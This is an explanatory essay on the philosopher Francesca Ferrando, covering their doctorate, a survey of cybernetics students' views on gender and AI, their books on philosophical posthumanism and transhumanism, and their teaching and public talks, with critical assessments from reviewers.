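# Francesca Ferrando: From a Doctorate in Rome to Teaching Posthumanism at New York University

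## Who is Francesca Ferrando, and how did they come to posthumanism?

Francesca Ferrando (they/them) is an Italian-born philosopher who has taught at New York University since 2014. They write on posthumanism, a family of views that question the idea of "the human" as a fixed, superior and separate kind of being. Their first research on artificial intelligence was a survey of cybernetics students in England in 2010 and 2011, hosted by the engineer Kevin Warwick. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with technological threats to human survival, carries Ferrando's biography on its *Advisory Board* page. *Projects & Community Building*, a page on Ferrando's website, lists them on the editorial board of the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*, along with Warwick and the philosophers of technology Luciano Floridi and Mark Coeckelbergh.

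Humanism, in the sense Ferrando opposes, takes man as the measure of all things. *Francesca Ferrando, 'Philosophical Posthumanism'*, a review of Ferrando's 2019 book in Theory, Culture & Society, says that this standard excludes by its nature, and that Ferrando's examples of the excluded range from enslaved people to victims of the Nazi and Rwandan genocides. Posthumanism rejects this standard, and Ferrando's own version, philosophical posthumanism, does so in three layers: post-humanism, post-anthropocentrism (no longer ranking humans above everything else) and post-dualism (no longer dividing the world into opposed pairs such as human and machine).

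Transhumanism has a similar name to posthumanism but a different starting point. Transhumanists want humans to use science and technology to enhance themselves, for example to live much longer, and some of them call the resulting beings "posthuman". The shared vocabulary causes a good deal of confusion, which Ferrando (2013) tried to reduce in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms* by treating "posthuman" as an umbrella term for several distinct movements. In *The Posthuman*, their doctoral dissertation from the same year, Ferrando calls transhumanism an "ultra-humanism" because it keeps the Enlightenment's faith in reason and progress. A cyborg is a being that is part organism and part machine; Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word in 1960.

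### From Turin to Rome

Most of the dates of Ferrando's education come from Ferrando's own account. In March 2001, they earned a degree in literature and philosophy from the University of Turin, specializing in English and Spanish and writing a thesis on gender. Ferrando counts it as a combined bachelor's and master's, but some short biographies list only the bachelor's. In July 2001, they earned a master's in gender studies from the Netherlands Research School of Women's Studies at Utrecht, in a program directed by the feminist philosopher Rosi Braidotti. Some biographies list Braidotti as the degree's supervisor, but Ferrando describes her only as the program's director, which is the safer statement.

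Ferrando acquired most of the tools in Utrecht, where in April 2001 they took an intensive course with Sandra Harding, a founder of standpoint theory. The theory holds that people's place in society shapes what they can know. People at the margins have to learn the views of those at the centre as well as their own, while people at the centre don't have to learn the views of those at the margins, so the view from the margins may be more objective. Ferrando later based two of the survey's questions on this idea.

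Braidotti's influence is just as clear. Ferrando quotes a passage in which Braidotti describes the modern subject as a man who defined himself by excluding woman, the racialized other and nature. Ferrando's claim about AI adds the machine to that list. The debt to feminism has remained explicit since. In *Gender and Posthuman*, Ferrando and Marino (2015) edited an issue of the Naples journal *La camera blu* on this inheritance, and the abstract states that "Posthumanism stems from Feminism".

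Ferrando's 2003 master's in translation from Turin had less influence, though the dissertation often argues from the history of words. It traces "transhumanism" back to Dante's verb *trasumanar*, which describes passing beyond the human in the presence of God, and "robot" to *robota*, Czech for forced labour. From 2003 to 2008 Ferrando worked as a researcher and webmaster at CIRSDe, Turin's centre for women's and gender studies, and also did some journalism and television. The sociologist Chiara Saraceno was one of the centre's directors. That setting may explain why Ferrando later thought of handing out a questionnaire, although philosophers of Ferrando's school seldom collect data.

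From January 2010 to April 2012, Ferrando was a visiting scholar in philosophy at Columbia University in New York, with Achille Varzi as mentor. Varzi works on ontology, the study of what exists, and the last chapters of the dissertation's first part are ontological. Ferrando thanks Varzi in the acknowledgments without specifying what for. Ferrando received the doctorate from Roma Tre University in June 2013, supervised by Francesca Brezzi. Stefan Lorenz Sorgner was the referee for its European label. Evi Sampanikou and Warwick reviewed the thesis, part of which had come out of Warwick's own department.

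### The dissertation

The full title is *The Posthuman: Philosophical Posthumanism and Its Others*, and the text is 238 pages long. Ferrando wanted to distinguish the schools that share the word "posthuman" and to add something original to one of them. The first part is historical and theoretical, and is organized around three questions.

Ferrando answers the question "What is Philosophical Posthumanism?" by tracing its genealogy from Martin Heidegger's "Letter on Humanism" (1947) through postmodernism to the literary theorists of the 1980s and 1990s. These include Ihab Hassan, an early user of the term; Donna Haraway, whose 1985 manifesto made the cyborg a figure for mixed identity; and Katherine Hayles, who criticized the idea that minds could exist without bodies. In this account, philosophical posthumanism is a twenty-first-century offshoot that is still developing.

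The question "Of which 'human' is the posthuman a 'post'?" is central to Ferrando's political argument. Ferrando writes that Western societies have both granted and withdrawn human status. For long periods, "human" in practice meant white, male, heterosexual citizens with property, with women and slaves at the boundary of the category. If "the human" never included all humans, nobody can go beyond it without first asking how the people it left out understood their own humanity. For Ferrando, recognizing differences among humans comes first, and recognizing animals and machines develops from that.

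Ferrando turns from biology to physics for the last question, "Have we always been posthuman?" In Ferrando's view, there are no sharp lines between living and non-living or natural and artificial, and a human being is one node in a material network. Ferrando looks for support in string theory, in which particles arise from tiny vibrating loops of energy, and in the hypothesis that our universe is one of many. Ferrando shrewdly objects that writers on the many-universes hypothesis, free to imagine any possibility, keep imagining copies of themselves.

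This is the weakest stretch of the dissertation. Ferrando admits in a footnote that string theory has no experimental support, yet relies on it heavily in the main text. Ferrando also equates the observer effect (measuring a thing disturbs it) with the measurement problem (why a quantum measurement yields one definite result), but physicists distinguish the two. Even if string theory were confirmed, it would not settle how anyone ought to treat a woman, an animal or a robot, and the historical argument about exclusion does not depend on any of this physics.

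In an appendix, Ferrando applies the argument to scholars. Ferrando calls the habit of writing about the posthuman while citing only white male thinkers "hegemonic essentialism", and gives a personal example of how to correct it. While compiling a history of women artists who had shaped posthuman aesthetics, Ferrando found hardly any Black artists. An African-American friend suggested changing perspective, and with it the search terms. This led Ferrando to Afrofuturism and a large body of work that the first search had missed.

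The thesis won the Vittorio Sainati prize in 2014. The publisher Edizioni ETS runs the competition. According to its call for entries, *Premio di studio Vittorio Sainati*, the prize is for the best doctoral thesis on a philosophical subject, and the winner receives a plaque from the President of the Republic. The biographical note printed with Ferrando's *Riflessioni aperte sul Postumanesimo Filosofico*, in a University of Turin journal, records the prize and names the president, Giorgio Napolitano. ETS published the thesis in Italian as a book in 2016.

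### The Reading survey

The second part of the dissertation, "Is the Post-Human a Post-Woman?", began with Ferrando's trip to Vienna in November 2009 to meet Kevin Warwick at a conference. Archives of IT's *Professor Kevin Warwick final interview transcript* (2019) describes Warwick as a British engineer known for connecting computers directly to the human nervous system, and nicknamed Captain Cyborg. In 1998 he had worn a chip under his skin that opened doors and switched on lights at the University of Reading. In 2002 surgeons implanted an array of one hundred electrodes in a nerve of his left arm, and he moved a robotic arm in Reading from New York over the internet.

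At the Vienna conference, Warwick said that human beings were destined to be a subspecies. Ferrando took this less as a prediction than as a challenge to the fixed idea of the human, and decided that Warwick was the scientist to work with. Ferrando was drawn to his interest in bodies. AI pioneers such as Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec had treated the biological body as something to leave behind, whereas Warwick wanted to join flesh and machine. Ferrando's reading of the subspecies remark is generous, because by Ferrando's own summary Warwick also predicted that machines would become more intelligent than any human who did not merge with technology.

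Ferrando was at Reading from October 2010 to January 2011 and ran the survey there from November. They used it to study how far gender and other human differences shape the development of AI and artificial life. Ferrando sat in on classes first and found that most of the students knew little about gender studies or feminism. With Warwick's advice, Ferrando chose plain wording and kept the usual male/female pair, despite not accepting it as a complete account of gender. More than one hundred first-year, third-year and doctoral students in the Department of Cybernetics answered. Most were men in their early twenties, and white English respondents were the largest group.

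Ferrando analysed seven of the eleven questions. The other four were about whether contact with AI would change the gender balance, whether AI courses should cover gender, whether any AI experiment could make use of gender difference, and why the respondent had taken up the field. The text ranks the answers but gives no percentages.

| Question | How the answers fell |
|---|---|
| Do you think of a cyborg as he, she, it or none? | Neutral or male for the large majority |
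| Do you think of a robot as he, she, it or none? | Nobody chose "she" |
| Does gender have a role in the production of AI? | Mixed |
| Does it matter whether a man or a woman conceives a robot? | "No" slightly ahead, then "maybe", then "yes" |
| Will gender be a significant category in the future? | Mixed |
| Will AI give one sex more of an advantage? | "I don't know", then "male", then "female" |
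| Will race and ethnicity be significant in the development of AI? | Mixed |

In the written comments, one student thought a robotic fridge that throws beer at people was far more likely to be a man's invention, so gender could affect what a robot was for. Another felt that men in AI were obsessed with creation, while women, who can give birth, cared more about useful tools. One respondent who expected men to gain more from AI pointed to military funding, and one who expected women to gain more said that women live longer and would need more care. On race, a respondent thought robots would probably speak with American accents. Ferrando rephrased this as "white American" and called it a form of neo-colonization.

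Ferrando's first main conclusion was that a predominantly male imagination was shaping AI, as shown by the fact that nobody called the robot "she". The second was that gender will persist in machines even though they have no biological sex, because people find it easier to deal with a machine that fits a familiar social type. Ferrando cites experiments by Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices. Ferrando also cites Pearl, a robot nurse from Carnegie Mellon University whose designers gave it a female persona and varied its lips and voice to see how people responded.

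Ferrando then argues that women, Black people and gay people have won recognition as subjects in their own right, leaving vacant the place of the symbolic "other" against which the traditional Western subject defined himself. Ferrando fears that the robot will fill it, as the slave who must never rebel, and that people will then despise robots for their distance from the human norm. Ferrando proposes treating AI as another type of intelligence that need not resemble the human kind. The questionnaire asked about pronouns, scientists and social categories, and did not test any of this. The argument about the "other" comes from the theory that Ferrando brought to Reading.

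The data are too weak to support the conclusion about male imagination. The category "neutral or male" combines students who pictured a man with those who pictured a thing, and someone who calls a robot "it" has not imagined it as male. The respondents all came from one department and were mostly men, and Ferrando surveyed no comparison group, such as historians or nurses, so the answers cannot show whether engineers differ from other people. The pronoun someone uses for a robot also doesn't show how that person would design a machine.

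Ferrando scaled back some of the claims when the chapter became a journal article in 2014. They disclaimed any sociological analysis, described the data as a starting point for cultural reflection, and said they had chosen quotations that were common or original. They also sorted the comments slightly differently. In the dissertation, they counted the remark that AI is like a toaster, and that a machine needs no gender, as a "yes" to the question about gender's role, but in the article they counted it as a "no". The survey is now also a historical document, since it predates the public chatbots by more than a decade and its examples of AI are mostly machines with bodies, such as Pearl and the Roomba vacuum.

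Later research supports the observation about robots better than the inference drawn from it. *Gender and Robots* (2022), a literature review, concludes that people tend to think of robots as male even when nothing about the machine suggests a gender. Older adults asked to draw a robot mostly gave it male or neutral features. When a mixed group of men and women named a robot with no human features, only 1% chose a female name. These people were not cybernetics students, which suggests that the Reading respondents' habit was a common one and did not come from their department. *Gender and Robots* also reports that in a hospital that had acquired a robot, high-status men were excited by it and regarded it as genderless, while women and lower-status men, who felt it was out of their control, called it "he".

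## What do Ferrando's books argue?

Ferrando's books build on a vocabulary that Ferrando first set out in a short article. *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms* came out in the journal *Existenz* in the fall of 2013, a few months after the doctorate, and shares much of its wording with the dissertation. The article compares five movements' views of the human.

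In this account, posthumanism took shape among feminist literary critics in the 1990s, while scholars in cultural studies developed their own version. Philosophical posthumanism grew out of both around the turn of the century. It aims to re-examine every field of philosophy and find where philosophers assumed that humans are the centre of things.

Transhumanists all support human enhancement but differ in their politics. Libertarian transhumanists trust the free market to protect a right to enhance oneself. Democratic transhumanists want equal access, because enhancements that only the rich can buy would deepen divisions of class, race and sex. Extropians, who follow the philosopher Max More, believe in perpetual progress, optimism and rational thinking. Ferrando criticizes all of them for writing about "the human" as if everyone had always been counted as human, and for expecting nearly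 all improvements in life to come from technology, which Ferrando calls techno-reductionism. Ferrando argues that a philosophy of the future built mainly on advanced technology would be classist, because much of the world's population is still struggling to survive. This last criticism doesn't fit the democratic transhumanists well, since they are themselves worried about unequal access.

Antihumanists reject the modern faith in reason, progress and free will, and many of them follow Michel Foucault in announcing the "death of Man". Ferrando agrees with their critique but rejects this announcement for two reasons. The first is that it relies on an opposition between dead and alive, but this objection is little more than a play on Foucault's metaphor. The second, better reason is that humanist habits don't disappear because a philosopher has pronounced them dead. Ferrando therefore prefers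 Jacques Derrida's deconstruction, which works on inherited ideas from within.

The new materialists are feminist thinkers who felt that late postmodern theory had focused so much on language and culture that it neglected the physical world. Karen Barad, one of the main theorists, joked that the only thing that no longer seemed to matter was matter. The new materialists treat matter as active and always changing, and Ferrando counts them as a branch of posthumanism. Ferrando gives metahumanism only a few lines. It draws on Gilles Deleuze and treats the body as a shifting network of relations. Ferrando warns readers not to confuse it with "metahumanity", a word from superhero comics.

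Writers use "posthuman" for all of these. The worst confusion is between the transhumanists' meaning, a future being, and Ferrando's, a way of understanding beings who exist now. Someone who says "we should welcome the posthuman" could be asking for gene editing or for a history of who has counted as human.

Ferrando also takes a side in the article, concluding that posthumanism is the more comprehensive view. For example, Ferrando writes that a posthumanist can support migration to other planets but not "colonizing" them, because posthumanism has roots in postcolonial thought. The article has since appeared in Italian, Polish, Hungarian, Portuguese and Spanish, so many people reading in languages other than English probably first encountered Ferrando through it.

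### From the dissertation to *Philosophical Posthumanism*

Bloomsbury published *Philosophical Posthumanism* in 2019, three years after the Italian book, *Il Postumanesimo filosofico e le sue alterità*. Thomas Steinbuch (2020), reviewing the English book in *Philosophy in Review*, describes it as an expanded and updated translation of the Italian. But the text started in English, as the dissertation, and some sentences in the 2019 book are unchanged from it. The book's three parts take up the three questions of the dissertation's first part. The Reading survey is not one of the book's parts.

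Ferrando made the book easier to use than the thesis. It has about thirty short chapters with questions for titles, an eleven-page list of further questions at the front, and interludes that help readers keep their place. Rosi Braidotti, who edits the series in which the book appeared, wrote the preface, so her support for the book is not independent.

Journals in several fields reviewed the book. Yvonne Förster's review appeared in *AI & Society* (2020), and others ran in the philosophy journal *Sophia* (2019), in *Theology and Science*, and in a journal on religion and nature (2021). The *Sophia* reviewer recommended the book as a university textbook, and posthumanism.in reprints that line in *About Philosophical Posthumanism*.

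Russell Kilbourn (2021), writing for the Canadian Society for Continental Philosophy, says one of the book's greatest services is that it clearly distinguishes transhumanism from posthumanism. Other readers still blurred the distinction. Roberto Manzocco (2020), in *Philosophical Posthumanism by Francesca Ferrando*, reports that Ferrando sees transhumanism as a manifestation of posthumanist philosophy, although Ferrando had called the two related but independent. Nikola Danaylov (2021), in *Francesca Ferrando on Philosophical Posthumanism*, calls Ferrando's book the best on transhumanism he has read.

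### The three layers

**Post-humanism** is the claim that "the human" is plural, and that becoming human is a process. Ferrando builds the argument from feminist theory. Simone de Beauvoir held that society makes women into women, and Judith Butler argued that people produce gender by performing it repeatedly. Ferrando likewise says that a person becomes human by taking in a society's norms and keeping or refusing them. If so, other people can also deny someone the status of human.

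One of Ferrando's examples is Carl Linnaeus, the Swedish naturalist who named our species. Paul Clinton Corrigan (2020), reviewing *Philosophical Posthumanism* for the Hong Kong Review of Books, found the pages on Linnaeus especially striking. In the tenth edition of *Systema Naturae*, Linnaeus called Europeans sanguine, Africans indolent and Native Americans obstinate, so a supposedly neutral description of the species contained a ranking of people. Ferrando argues that even the name "Mammalia" came from the politics of breastfeeding.

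Post-humanism rules out speaking of "humanity" as if it had one history. It also rules out embracing robots and aliens as exciting new "others" while ignoring feminism and the study of race. Ferrando had already criticized some scholars for this in 2013.

Steinbuch points out that Ferrando's model of patriarchy is Western, though he says one can't blame Ferrando for this gap. He argues that Chinese patriarchy works through face and the shame of disobedience rather than through intimidation, as Western patriarchy does, so taking apart the Chinese idea of the human would need a different argument. Ferrando does say in the book that it focuses mainly on the Western genealogy. That is a fair limit for one volume, but it leaves the plural history of the human incomplete.

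**Post-anthropocentrism** is the claim that humans are not superior to other beings or exceptional among them. In *Riflessioni aperte sul Postumanesimo Filosofico*, Ferrando argues that humans share much of their DNA with other animals, and that the category "non-human" lumps together creatures as different as gorillas and jellyfish only to mark them all as lower. Ferrando adds that humans are causing a mass extinction, and that damage to an ecosystem harms the humans in it. On this view, people should not treat other species as mere resources or put machines at the top in humans' place.

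The ecological argument is the strongest of these, although someone who cared only about humans could accept it too. The argument from DNA is weaker, because a person can accept that humans share ancestry with other animals and still think that the ability to reason gives humans a higher standing.

Reviewers also questioned whether humans can leave the human viewpoint at all. Manzocco calls what lies beyond it "largely unknowable". Alexander Thomas, in Theory, Culture & Society, asks whether Ferrando means that people should consider the interests of other species or that they can somehow know the world as other species do. Ferrando admits that posthumanism is a theory by and for humans, but writes that the messages of other species are "still very clear". Thomas takes this to be mainly an ethical claim and finds it hard to say what action follows. The ethical claim is easy to defend, because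 people can see that whales do badly in a polluted sea without knowing what it is like to be a whale. Nothing in the book supports the stronger claim that people can know the world as other species do.

**Post-dualism** is the layer that Ferrando added. Aleksandar Talovic (2020), in *Towards the Posthuman Here and Now*, notes that Braidotti's posthumanism already combined the other two. Ferrando argues that a society might overcome racism, sexism and even anthropocentrism, but if its members still habitually divide the world into opposed pairs and rank one side above the other, they will find someone new to treat as inferior. Ferrando's example is again the robot.

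Post-dualism also rules out reversing the old ranking. Ferrando argues that respecting the other side from a distance is not enough either, and criticizes Emmanuel Levinas on this point. Levinas held that another person is absolutely other, and that I must not reduce them to a version of myself. Ferrando replies that this still leaves two sides facing each other. In Ferrando's view, self and other exist through their relations, while each keeps what is specific to it. Steinbuch considers this one of the book's main results because it extends responsibility to nonhuman beings.

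Thomas's objection to post-dualism is the most serious in any of the reviews. Ethical judgments need distinctions, and Ferrando writes that posthumanism challenges "sentiocentrism", the view that the capacity to feel is what counts morally. That capacity is why a vet anaesthetizes a dog before surgery but a mechanic doesn't anaesthetize a car. Thomas fears that blurring the distinction between things that can feel and things that can't could have disastrous consequences as technology develops. Ferrando has a partial reply, because they reject only strict and hierarchical dualisms and say that posthumanism depends on recognizing diversity. They can therefore agree that the dog and the car differ, but they don't offer a way to decide which differences should change how we treat something. Thomas suggests borrowing from complexity theory, in which everything is connected but one can still draw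 working boundaries around systems.

Thomas also dislikes the book's tone. Ferrando calls posthumanism a "philosophy of mediation", doesn't completely dismiss any school of thought, and ends with a chapter called "Concluding Celebration". Thomas finds this too passive after so much about genocide and extinction. The tone follows from Ferrando's belief that every viewpoint is partial, which makes it hard to declare an opponent simply wrong. Thomas also sees a tension between this belief and the final chapters, where Ferrando looks to physics for something closer to a universal truth. Steinbuch and Talovic, however, admire those chapters for their imagination.

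Two smaller criticisms concern Nietzsche and religion. Steinbuch agrees that Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, a higher type of human, is anthropocentric and hierarchical, but argues that Nietzsche's questions about who, what and where he is are close to Ferrando's. Kilbourn says the book pays too little attention to the question of God and turns instead to contemporary forms of spirituality.

### Technology as a way of revealing

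Ferrando's account of technology starts from Martin Heidegger's essay "The Question Concerning Technology", which argues that technology is a way in which things are revealed. Heidegger drew on the Greek word *technē*, which the Greeks connected with *poiēsis* (bringing something forth) and *epistēmē* (knowing). Most people think of technology as a set of tools, so they see controlling it well as the only problem, and the less control they have, the more urgently they want it. Heidegger asked what would become of this wish for mastery if technology were more than a means. His best-known example is a power station on the Rhine. Once it is there, even people who never operate it start to see the river as a supply of energy.

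Ferrando concludes from this that technology is part of being human and is neither an enemy nor a saviour. They connect this idea to Foucault's "technologies of the self", the practices by which people work on themselves, such as keeping a diary or fasting. This leads Ferrando to call evolution itself a "technology of existence". That definition is too broad, because it makes a bird's wing as much a technology as an aircraft's, and anyone writing a law about aircraft would need another word.

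The idea of "eco-technology" in *Riflessioni aperte* is more useful. Ferrando argues that a device's materials and disposal are part of what it is. Phones and laptops contain coltan, an ore that miners dig in rebel-held parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with great harm to civilians and national parks. Discarded electronics are toxic, and the satellites that phones depend on leave debris in orbit. Ferrando writes that progress for some people must not harm other people or other species. Heidegger's lesson about the river also applies here, because someone looking at a phone in a shop learns nothing about the mine.

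### An example: radical life extension

Suppose a company develops a treatment that lets people live to 200. A transhumanist will want to know whether it is safe, how soon it will be ready and whether the next version could reach 500. In his principles, Max More calls for challenging the inevitability of ageing and death, so transhumanists have little need to defend the goal. Their political argument is about access. A libertarian transhumanist asks whether the state has any right to forbid the treatment, and a democratic one asks how everybody can get it.

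Ferrando would start with the body that the treatment is meant to improve. In the dissertation, Ferrando examines "Primo Posthuman", a future body designed by the transhumanist artist Natasha Vita-More. A chart compares the present human body, which has a limited lifespan and "legacy genes" and wears out, with the new one, which is ageless and can be upgraded. The chart lists gender as restricted now and changeable in the future, and it leaves out race. Ferrando asks how the "histories and herstories" of actual bodies will affect the posthuman future. For the treatment, this means asking whom the company tested it on, whose ageing the company studied, and whether people who now die young for lack of clean water are among those whose lives it extends.

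Ferrando also asks who "we" are when transhumanists say that we will overcome our biology. The phrase separates mind from body, as Descartes did. Ferrando also suspects an old religious wish behind it, and reads "radical life extension" as a newer name for immortality. They cite the historian David Noble, who argued that a longing for salvation drives modern technologists. The idea of eco-technology raises the further question of how several billion more long-lived consumers would affect other species.

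These questions would improve a debate about the treatment but wouldn't settle it. A health minister who has to approve or refuse the drug gets a clear answer from More and a list of things to investigate from Ferrando. Some of Ferrando's criticism also needs softening, as they partly acknowledge in a footnote thanking Vita-More for explaining that transhumanists do value the body and try to keep it healthy. The suspicion about religion isn't an argument against the drug either, because a treatment can work whatever its inventors long for. Ferrando has since discussed the subject with one of its best-known advocates, Aubrey de Grey, in an interview recorded at Princeton in November 2019.

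### *The Art of Being Posthuman*

Ferrando's next book, *The Art of Being Posthuman*, moves from defining posthumanism to living it, and is marketed as a "self-help guide". The publisher lists the release date as December 2023, while Ferrando's page on the book gives fall 2023 or winter 2024, which explains why people cite it under both years.

The book consists of eight meditations, on the self, human evolution, biology, ecology, the cosmos, technology, society and being. Miriana Maio (2024), in *The Art of Being Posthuman*, traces the form to Descartes, who wrote six meditations. Descartes doubted everything until only his own thinking was left. Ferrando asks "who are we?" of the individual, the society, the species and the planet together. Readers can take the meditations in any order, and each closes with a "Farewell" that suggests which to read next.

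The book introduces existential posthumanism, which Ferrando defines as "a path of self-enquiry and self-discovery, aimed at full existential awareness". Stefano Rozzoni (2024), in *The Art of Being Posthuman*, explains that it builds on "interbeing", the Buddhist teacher Thích Nhất Hạnh's term for the idea that nothing exists by itself. Ferrando writes that each of us is "(p)art" of everything, meaning both a part of the world and a work of art in progress. In the second meditation, Ferrando asks readers to "declutter" their habits of human superiority. Ferrando's account of technology has also become more personal. It now describes technology as something that we are, and Ferrando rewrites Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" as "I am…online; therefore, I am".

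Thomas had complained that *Philosophical Posthumanism* promised a practice without making clear what to do. The new book partly answers this complaint. Ferrando discusses schooling, parenthood and the handling of personal data, and coins "philosophical greenwashing" for talk about the biosphere that leads to no action. They also wrote exercises to go with the meditations, but readers have to download these from Polity's website, and Rozzoni wishes that Ferrando had included them in the printed book. Ferrando went on to write *Existential Posthumanism: A Manifesto*. New Books Network devotes a podcast episode to it, *How to Manifest a Posthuman Existence Not Only in Theory*, which includes the question of how existential posthumanism differs from spirituality.

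Reviews of this book have been friendlier and less probing than those of the last one. Rozzoni, writing in the *Journal of Posthumanism*, praises the storytelling and thinks both newcomers and specialists will benefit. Maio praises the clear language but would have liked a glossary and footnotes. Bimal Pratap Shah, in *Identity, technology and ethics in modern era* (Kathmandu Post, 2024), reads the book as a defence of people living under surveillance and censorship. Shah concentrates on "existential dignity", a value Ferrando attributes to all beings, including technological ones. A company that uses people's data to steer them against their own beliefs violates that dignity.

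None of the three discusses what to do when one being's dignity conflicts with another's, though the book contains a hard case. Ferrando wrote it during the COVID-19 pandemic and uses the virus, spelled "viru-us", as an example of how humans and non-humans exist through each other. The example is good biology, but if all beings have existential dignity, the virus presumably has it too, and a doctor who gives a vaccine has already decided that the patient matters more than the virus.

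## What does Ferrando teach, and how do they reach the public?

Ferrando is an adjunct assistant professor in Liberal Studies, an undergraduate program at New York University. American universities usually hire adjuncts part-time, for a course or a term, and don't give them tenure. Ferrando uses this title in their own account of their career, and the Lifeboat Foundation repeats it. Others give Ferrando a higher title. A futurist YouTube host, whose post the Lifeboat Foundation also carries, introduces Ferrando as an assistant professor, which normally means a full-time job that can lead to tenure. Ferrando is "Professor" in Interalia Magazine's *About Francesca Ferrando* and in the March 2026 issue of *POSTHUMAN NEWS*, the newsletter of the Global Posthuman Network, which Ferrando founded. American students call almost anyone who teaches them "professor", so the word isn't false, but readers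 elsewhere may think Ferrando holds a chair.

NYU's own records are consistent with the humbler title. Its *Faculty Information* lists more than 3,100 full-time faculty, including some in Liberal Studies, but not Ferrando.

### The courses

Ferrando started at NYU in the fall of 2014, while also a visiting scholar at Columbia's institute for research on women, gender and sexuality, where Alondra Nelson was their mentor. Before that, they lectured on the philosophy of the posthuman to doctoral students in gender studies in Naples from 2011 to 2013, and taught creative writing in Turin's schools and public libraries from 2003 to 2007.

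At NYU, Ferrando teaches in a sequence called Global Works and Society, which covers ancient, then medieval and modern, then contemporary philosophy. Their main course is the contemporary one, "From Humanism to Posthumanism". They first taught it in the spring of 2015, and often teach it to two or three groups in the same semester. Ferrando describes the course in *TEACH*, a page on their website. Students read Darwin on evolution, Nietzsche on the overhuman and Heidegger on technology, and learn to tell posthumanism from transhumanism, antihumanism and new materialism. In the four workshops that follow, students argue about the pros and cons of human enhancement, what being posthuman would mean in daily life, and how a posthuman society could be equal and just.

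If the course description has stayed much the same since 2015, Ferrando was using the workshop on daily life to have students try out the philosophy several years before publishing a guide to doing so, *The Art of Being Posthuman*. Reviewers treated practice as the new element in that book, Ferrando's second in English. By spring 2024, Ferrando was calling the course "From Humans to Posthumans".

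In the ancient course, "Envisioning Human Existence", students begin with Sumerian, Babylonian and Egyptian texts and go on to Persian, Hindu and Buddhist literature. One theme is the search for immortality. Ferrando's description mentions no Greeks, so Steinbuch's complaint about a Western focus would be hard to make about this syllabus. In the spring of 2019, Ferrando also taught the middle course of the sequence, under the title "The Meaning of Life: Between Faith, Reason and Visions".

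Ferrando reports that the contemporary course routinely scores 4.9 out of 5 in student evaluations. They don't say how many students responded or what other courses score, and they chose the comments that appear on the page, so the praise doesn't show how the course compares with others. One student wrote in 2023 that it "began as a required course", and another, in 2020, had never taken an interest in bioethics before. At least some of Ferrando's students did not enroll out of an interest in posthumanism, and teaching such students every semester gives a teacher a lot of practice in explaining it from scratch. A third student talked about the class at home with their father.

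### From television to YouTube

Before becoming known as a philosopher, Ferrando worked in the media. They belonged to the Piedmont section of the Order of Journalists, Italy's professional register, from 2005 to 2014, and earned a certificate in multimedia in 2006. According to the Wikipedia article *Francesca Ferrando*, they also published with Feltrinelli, a large Italian publisher, and were a commentator on the 2008 season of *Iride*, a television program on the channel Odeon 24. Its director was Irene Pivetti, who had presided over the lower house of the Italian parliament in the 1990s.

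In 2012 Ferrando gave a talk called "The Posthuman". The University of Zaragoza's *Francesca Ferrando*, a speaker biography, credits them with the first talk on the posthuman "in the history of TED talks". Interalia Magazine and Danaylov use nearly the same words, so all three probably copied one text and should count as one source. None of them names the event, so it is unclear whether Ferrando spoke at a conference run by TED or at a TEDx event, where local organizers use the TED brand under license and choose the speakers. Anyone repeating the claim should attribute it to Ferrando's biographies.

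The word "first" is also doubtful because Aubrey de Grey spoke about ending ageing at a TED conference in 2005. Transhumanists would call people who never age posthuman, so in their sense of the word, de Grey spoke about the posthuman seven years before Ferrando. The claim is more plausible in Ferrando's own sense of "posthuman".

Ferrando put the free video course on YouTube in 2017, two years before *Philosophical Posthumanism* came out in English, and it follows the same plan as the book. Three lessons explain "posthuman", transhumanism and posthumanism, and three more each cover one layer of philosophical posthumanism. Ferrando added three short "concepts" about whether we are already posthuman, the main difference between the two movements, and where each came from. A later version on the free learning site OpenLearn has quizzes and transcripts. The course is probably a better place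 to start than the book for someone who wants the argument without the physics.

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank with transhumanist roots, reposted the opening lessons. The lesson on the word "posthuman" appeared there in December 2017, and the next lesson, which received no comments there, is titled *What is TRANSHUMANISM?*

Ferrando has also recorded interviews with transhumanists, including de Grey and the Swedish futurist Anders Sandberg, and transhumanists have interviewed Ferrando. Danaylov, who runs a podcast about the technological singularity, interviewed Ferrando for two hours in January 2021. They discussed Greek mythology, Heidegger and why the history of a word matters. They also discussed why David Pearce's "Hedonistic Imperative", a proposal to abolish suffering through biotechnology, is a new version of the White Man's Burden, the colonial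 idea that Europeans had a duty to civilize everyone else. Although this was harsh criticism for an audience of transhumanists, Danaylov told listeners that the book was a must-read. The futurist host on YouTube asked Ferrando why they identify as a posthumanist and how posthumanism and transhumanism are related.

So a good part of the attention Ferrando gets outside universities comes from transhumanists, whose movement Ferrando criticizes. One reason must be that both use the word "posthuman". Another is that Ferrando's courses and videos explain transhumanism seriously, so transhumanists can watch them without feeling mocked.

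### An example: the talk at Tec de Monterrey

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Ferrando gave an online talk to students and staff of Tec de Monterrey, a Mexican university, to explain philosophical posthumanism and how it differs from other schools of thought. The university published a report with long quotations, which give a fair idea of how Ferrando speaks to people who have read none of the books.

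Ferrando began with a familiar example. A computer is useful, but it has also changed what people think work is and how they see each other compared with fifty years ago. Heidegger made the same argument about the power station on the Rhine, but Ferrando's version can be understood without knowing his work. Ferrando then widened the view to the whole planet, which has a hydrosphere of water, an atmosphere of air and now a "technosphere" too. To show how much people rely on it, they said that a third of the population would die within 25 days without electricity, streets and machines.

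The report gives no source for that figure. Even if it is right, it shows only that people depend on technology, as they depend on water. Ferrando made the stronger claim that technology has "ontological power", meaning that it helps determine what things are. The computer example supports that claim much better than the death toll, because it shows a tool changing what an activity is for the people who do it.

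The talk then became more personal. Ferrando said that the pandemic had reminded everyone that life ends, and that "even the sun ends". It had made people ask who they were, what they were doing here and what they would have done with their lives if they died tomorrow. Ferrando concluded that posthumanism after the pandemic could only be existential. This was a more direct introduction for listeners stuck at home in front of a screen than a comparison of five movements would have been.

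Ferrando also said they talk like this because people need to understand what is happening, and "we can't just put millions of references". They added that academic education attends only to the mind, and that posthumanists should learn from other traditions, including mystical experience. The proposal to use plain language is easier to accept than the proposal to learn from mystical experience, because listeners can check a plainly worded argument but have to take someone else's mystical experience on trust.

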